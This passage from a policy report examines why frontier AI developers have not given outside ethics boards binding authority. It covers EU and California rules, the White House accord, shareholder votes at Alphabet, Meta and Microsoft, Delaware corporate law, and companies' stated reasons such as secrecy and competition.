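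Published dissents would give a member who disagrees with the board an alternative to resigning. They would also help outsiders judge the board later. If two members warned of a danger that later appeared, people would know that the company had been warned and whose judgement to trust next time.

However, members may speak less freely if they expect their words to become public. Publishing dissents also seems to conflict with the anonymous voting that Tiell and colleagues suggest. Leaving published dissents unsigned would preserve anonymity, though on a committee of five, the company could probably guess who wrote them.

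### What governments ask for instead

Governments have mostly asked developers for auditors and committees of directors, and left ethics boards optional. The table compares the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, laws in Illinois and California, California's latest proposals, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

| Rule | What it provides | Recommendation it would meet | Force |
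|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Named overseers of serious risks; outside evaluation | Several independent sources; in part, a direct line to the directors | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Several independent sources | Law |
| California SB 813 | State-approved expert auditors | Several independent sources | Law, but companies need not hire them |
| California AB 1405 | A register of auditors, with rules on independence | Oversight of the overseers, for auditors only | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 |
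| California's November 2026 proposals | Compulsory testing; an emergency shutdown power | Binding decisions, made by the state | Proposal |
| White House accord | Internal checks, an outside auditor and a committee of directors | Several independent sources; a direct line to the directors | Voluntary |

The EU code leaves the most room for an ethics board. Companies that sign it must make clear who is responsible for overseeing systemic risks, and they can give the job to a committee of directors or to a separate independent council. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, except in cases such as when a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or when the company can't find a suitable evaluator. A company could meet the code by creating an external board, but the code doesn't require one.

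California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, focus on the quality of auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months.

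An audit report must describe whether the company followed its own safety standards. Checking this is not the main job of any of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, so the law could fill a gap. But neither California law requires developers to have an audit. Under SB 813, an audit would be relevant evidence if someone sued the company over harm from its AI, though it would not settle the case. That gives a cautious company some reason to pay for one.

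SB 813 also lets approved auditors charge market rates to the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule is weaker than the indirect funding Schuett and colleagues prefer, because a company can still choose a different auditor next year. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

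Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that expert auditors must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the law should require auditors to work on site at frontier developers.

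The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, go much further than the laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters reports that the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and that the experts want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

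Assigning auditors would directly address the pressure Saurous described. The shutdown power would be more forceful than any contract, since a company could not avoid it by paying damages. But it is meant for emergencies, whereas a board with a veto would act before the release. These are still proposals, which legislators can begin to turn into bills when they return on 7 December.

The White House accord, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is narrower. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms. Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to have an independent committee of directors receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

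This comes close to the risk committee Schuett and colleagues wanted, made up of directors with several sources of information. It would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have board safety committees. It could matter more at Google, since Alphabet's shareholders tried and failed to get a similar committee. Google's committee counts as "promised" until the company names it and publishes its duties. Microsoft did not sign.

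The accord is quite easy for its signatories to satisfy. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The directors on the committee would hear about problems from more people than before, but the accord does not oblige them to stop a release.

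## Reasons companies have given for declining

Companies rarely have to explain why they have not given an ethics board real power. None of the five developers seems to have commented publicly on shared boards, full-time outside members or published dissents on model releases. Google issued only a brief statement when it closed its 2019 council, and Meta has not explained why its Oversight Board has no authority over AI models.

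Companies explain themselves most fully when shareholders propose a change that the directors oppose. In the US, the board usually prints its objections next to the proposal in the proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. Directors write these objections to win a vote, but the objections are dated statements from the company itself. Reasons that unnamed people give to reporters are weaker evidence, and reasons that outsiders infer are weaker still.

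### What shareholders asked for

*Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019), a letter to Alphabet's shareholders, urged them to support a Societal Risk Oversight Committee. In November 2019, more than 80 institutional investors with nearly $10 trillion under management privately asked Alphabet's board for a dialogue on matters such as privacy and freedom of expression. Alphabet refused, according to Morningstar's *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google* (2020), and a group of investors then proposed a committee on human rights risk. Trillium complained in a later proposal, *Alphabet, Inc* (2024), that it was unclear how the directors resolved conflicts between Google's AI principles and its financial goals.

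In the 2026 proposal, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of its audit committee. This was a much smaller change than creating an ethics board, because the committee already existed, its members were directors, and it would have gained no veto.

| Meeting | Proposal | In favour | Estimate without insiders' votes |
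|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Commission an outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on the use of data for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on the use of data for AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on the use of data for AI | 13.36% | — |
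| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% | — |

The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data company. Alphabet's insiders hold special shares with ten votes each, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of all votes. The analysis estimates how everyone else voted by assuming that all 8.36 billion votes from the special shares followed the board's advice. Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on SHARE's proposal, including abstentions. Without the special shares, about 4.01 billion votes remain, of which 461 million, or 11.5%, were in favour.

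Most other investors also sided with the directors, so the founders didn't defeat the proposal on their own. Those investors did oppose the founders on other questions. For example, support for a proposal to give every share one vote rises from 31% to an estimated 96% when the special shares are excluded. Their vote with the directors is a little surprising, because a survey by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, cited by SHARE, found that almost half of US investors wanted companies to write AI oversight into a charter or similar document. Perhaps many liked the idea in general but accepted Alphabet's explanation.

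Shareholders at all three companies voted on nearly the same proposal, which asked for a report on the risks of using other people's data unethically to build AI. Microsoft (2025) and *Meta AGM Results* give similar levels of support, but the results aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, while Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 61% of Meta's votes, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). If he opposed the proposal and every other shareholder voted, about 26% of the remaining votes supported it. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund was among the supporters at Meta. These votes show some demand for information about AI, but none was on an ethics board.

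Microsoft's next shareholder meeting is on 8 December 2026. In one proposal, shareholders ask the company to report on whether customers, such as armed forces, misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the filers' combined holdings at more than $300 million, almost four times last year's figure. The board opposes all four shareholder proposals, according to the stock news article *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), and none of them would create a body to oversee AI.

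Boards may soon give their reasons less often. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that shareholders submitted about 789 proposals to US companies in 2026, down from 951 the year before. In September, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these votes, proposed ending the agency's oversight and leaving the process to state officials. Microsoft agreed to leave its rules on who may submit proposals unchanged for one more year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). At Alphabet, SHARE's proposal received less than the 5% of the vote that current SEC rules require for resubmission the next year, so the directors may not have to answer it again soon.

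### Existing oversight is enough

Alphabet (2026) opposed SHARE's proposal mainly on the grounds that the whole board already oversees AI, three of its committees handle particular risks, and the directors have "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". The board added that broad wording in their charters lets the committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks change.

In overseeing AI, Alphabet's compensation committee handles AI talent, and its audit committee concentrates on financial matters and the reliability of the company's infrastructure. The Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet created in October 2025, covers legal, reputational and operational risks, including those from AI "as needed". It met once in 2025.

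SHARE's proposal seems unlikely to have led to Alphabet's new committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee as a sign that the proposal influenced the company. SHARE (2026) itself traces the committee to a June 2025 settlement with shareholders who had sued the directors over alleged antitrust violations. When Alphabet published the new charters that October, it also removed wording on civil and human rights that had been in the audit committee's charter since 2020.

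Alphabet had already worked with explicit wording on human rights for five years, so it is hard to believe that a sentence on AI would constrain the directors. Microsoft and Meta don't seem to find such wording a problem either. SHARE points out that each has a committee of directors whose charter mentions responsible or generative AI. In September, less than four months after Alphabet's shareholders voted in June, Google signed the White House accord and so promised an independent committee of directors. It is unclear why Google needed to promise this if the existing structure was enough.

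Alphabet's best reply is that AI now affects nearly everything the company does. If one committee took charge of AI, the other directors might pay less attention to it, and adding a sentence to a charter doesn't ensure that anyone reads safety reports. This is a reasonable argument against SHARE's proposal, which would have moved a duty from one group of directors to another.

Alphabet's claim that its existing oversight is sufficient is a much weaker argument against an outside board, because every layer it describes consists of its own managers or directors. The statement even counts the founders and the chief executive among the board's experts. They are knowledgeable, but an ethics board would be checking their decisions. Alphabet made a similar argument in 2019, when it told investors in its proxy statement that the board provided "Ongoing Monitoring of Societal Impact", as quoted in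 ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*. It has since added human rights to a charter and then removed them, so its confidence in existing oversight doesn't seem to depend much on what that oversight is.

The directors rejected the proposed outside assessment of misinformation on similar grounds. They cited Google's policies, its internal testing and its work with independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. But under the proposal, an outsider would also have recommended further steps, and shareholders would have received a summary. Testing a model for the company doesn't achieve that unless the tester may also publish its findings. DeepMind Health, part of the same corporate group, had once let outsiders decide what to investigate and publish what they found.

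Microsoft has given the same reason. In 2024 its board opposed six shareholder proposals, three of them on AI risks, and said it already had programmes and safeguards in each area, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. Microsoft can make this argument more convincingly than Alphabet because it has a charter that assigns AI to a committee and a published framework that states who approves a model, though none of these measures gives outsiders a vote.

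### What Delaware law lets directors hand over

Schuett and colleagues suggested that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to an ethics board, but no developer seems to have publicly given this as a reason for declining to create such a board. Alphabet came closest when it wrote that its board of directors is "ultimately responsible" for overseeing risk, but it was citing its own governance guidelines and did not claim that the law forbade SHARE's proposal.

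Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are all Delaware corporations. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, directors manage a company, or direct those who manage it, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors therefore can't simply delegate their role to an ethics board, but the charter can give some of their powers to others.

A charter could be amended, for example, to require an ethics board's consent before the company releases certain models. The directors would have to propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes would have to approve it. At Alphabet, Page and Brin have enough votes between them to approve one. An ethics board that receives a power this way may also take on the duties that come with it. It might then have to consider the company's interests when it votes, which would make it less independent than it looks.

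A charter can also create a special class of stock. Anthropic created one for the Trust, which uses its shares to elect a majority of the company's directors. This changes who chooses the directors but not their powers or duties.

Companies routinely sign contracts that limit what their directors can do later, such as a loan agreement that forbids dividends until the loan is repaid. But in February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down much of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, which required his approval for a wide range of decisions. The judge thought the agreement left the directors too little authority, though the bank could have put many of the same terms in its charter. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in January 2026 because the investor who challenged the agreement had sued too late.

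By then, the legislature had changed the law. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a company sign a contract with a current or future stockholder that requires somebody's consent before the company acts. The section seems to let a developer sell one share to a nonprofit ethics board and promise not to release any model above a danger threshold without the board's written approval. The company would have to receive something in return that its directors consider adequate, and the promise couldn't conflict with its charter. The directors would still owe the company their usual duties when they signed the contract and when they decided whether to honour it.

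If the ethics board owned no shares, the company would have to rely on the older and less certain rules for ordinary contracts. It could avoid this uncertainty by using its charter or selling the board a share.

Delaware law also lets directors delegate many decisions to a committee, but only directors may sit on a committee that exercises the board's own powers. This may be one reason OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no members from outside the board, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have said so. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so Delaware's rules don't determine what it could do.

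The law therefore affects how a company would set up a board with binding authority much more than whether it could have one. The best legal objection is that a court might look harder at a contract that covers more of a company's business. Meta's promise to obey rulings on posts affects a tiny part of its business, while a veto over new models at OpenAI or Anthropic would affect most of what the company sells. But OpenAI has already accepted a contract that lets its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halt any release.

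### Secrecy and security

Companies cite secrecy when they set the terms for outside evaluators, as OpenAI did with Apollo. An unnamed source told Engadget that secrecy was also a possible reason for Meta's hesitation over the Oversight Board's work with other companies.

In July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the same statement, he said that parts of the code could expose trade secrets.

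Secrecy doesn't explain the votes at Alphabet. The proposals on misinformation and data both allowed the company to leave out proprietary information, and the board didn't argue that any of the three AI proposals in the table would reveal secrets. It did raise that objection to another proposal at the same meeting, opposing a report on immigration policy partly because it would expose sensitive strategic data.

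Four of the five developers have already given METR access, which is the strongest evidence against secrecy as a general reason for declining. A company's best reply is that each additional person could leak information, which could help attackers as well as rivals. Giving a ten-member board full access to a model's code would be a security problem. But the members could vote after hearing from one or two evaluators who already have access, and most release decisions wouldn't require anyone to keep details of how the model works.

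### Speed and competition

Anthropic has given the clearest explanation based on competition, though it was for dropping its own commitment, not for declining an ethics board. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

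Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

The argument would apply to any outside board that could stop a model at only one company. But OpenAI faces the same competitors, and its SSC can halt a release without showing that they will wait. OpenAI also paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, though no agreement required its rivals to slow down.

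Anthropic could reply that OpenAI's pauses were short, while its own pledge might have kept it from competing for as long as a safety problem remained unsolved. That difference is serious because a company that loses its best researchers and customers during a year-long pause may then have little influence on how others build AI.

But the argument is about when a pause makes sense, and it doesn't show that management should decide. Someone still has to judge whether Anthropic has a significant lead and how dangerous its rivals' models are, and its managers have an obvious interest in the answers. An outside board could apply the same test. Anthropic could instruct the board to consider competitors' behaviour and to lift a pause if it thought the pause was making things worse.

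Meta gave a related reason when it refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. He also warned it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code. Google's Walker shared Meta's worry that it could slow AI in Europe, but Google signed anyway. Meta's best reply is that the code is optional. The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and Meta can try to show that it complies in other ways.

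The refusal is weak evidence about Meta's attitude to ethics boards. Kaplan objected to the code as a whole, which covers many other subjects, including copyright, and doesn't require an ethics board. Meta later signed the White House accord, which also calls for an outside auditor but leaves much more to the company. A plausible inference is that Meta minds detailed rules more than outside review, but Meta has not said this.

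### Missing standards and absent governments

OpenAI said that embedded assessments had no agreed standards yet, but Anthropic had given METR wider access despite this. The best argument for OpenAI's position is that early arrangements tend to become the standard, so a company may reasonably want to try something small before others copy it.

The argument is even weaker when applied to directors' basic duties. In guidance that SHARE quotes, the US standards agency NIST already recommends that organisations "establish board committees for AI risk management and oversight functions". Alphabet could have followed this advice without waiting for agreement on how outsiders should test a model.

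Developers have also said that governments should set the rules. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for independent audits and an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He did not argue on either occasion that private ethics boards should stay out of these decisions. None of the five developers seems to have rejected a board on that ground, so the argument comes mostly from outsiders speaking on the companies' behalf.

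The argument that oversight should come from law rather than private boards is still a good one. Nobody elects an ethics board, and a law could bind every developer at once, which would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. But a company can support a law and accept private oversight until the law takes effect. OpenAI already combines private oversight with legal enforcement, since its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) makes decisions under agreements that California's attorney general can enforce. The federal government has mostly asked the companies to supervise themselves.

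### Loss of power

No developer has publicly given the reason Schuett and colleagues predicted, which is loss of company power. This is unsurprising, since admitting it would make a company look bad, but any claim that it was a motive therefore has to rest on how companies behave.

The companies' behaviour fits the prediction fairly well. Anthropic gives METR access but no vote, OpenAI gives its veto to a committee of directors, and Meta lets outsiders rule on posts but not on models. If secrecy were the main obstacle, Anthropic would have been more reluctant to give METR access. If the law were the main obstacle, the companies would probably have said so, because it is the most respectable reason they could give.

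A more sympathetic explanation for the same pattern is that a company might reasonably welcome outsiders' advice but want the final decision to belong to people who answer for it. Directors can lose their seats or be sued over a terrible decision, while an outside evaluator usually risks only its reputation. This would explain why OpenAI and the White House accord both rely on directors, but it explains less well why Meta gave binding power over posts to people outside its board of directors.

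Companies are more open about wanting control when the challenge comes from shareholders. Alphabet's directors defended the founders' extra votes by saying the capital structure gives the company strategic flexibility. The founders' special share at Anthropic had a similar purpose, according to The Information's unnamed sources. These statements are about investors, who might push a company toward more risk, so they don't prove that the same leaders would resist an ethics board.

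Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best counterexample to the prediction, because nobody seems to have forced the company to create it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more day-to-day power, but OpenAI limited its own ability to take that power away only under pressure from two attorneys general.
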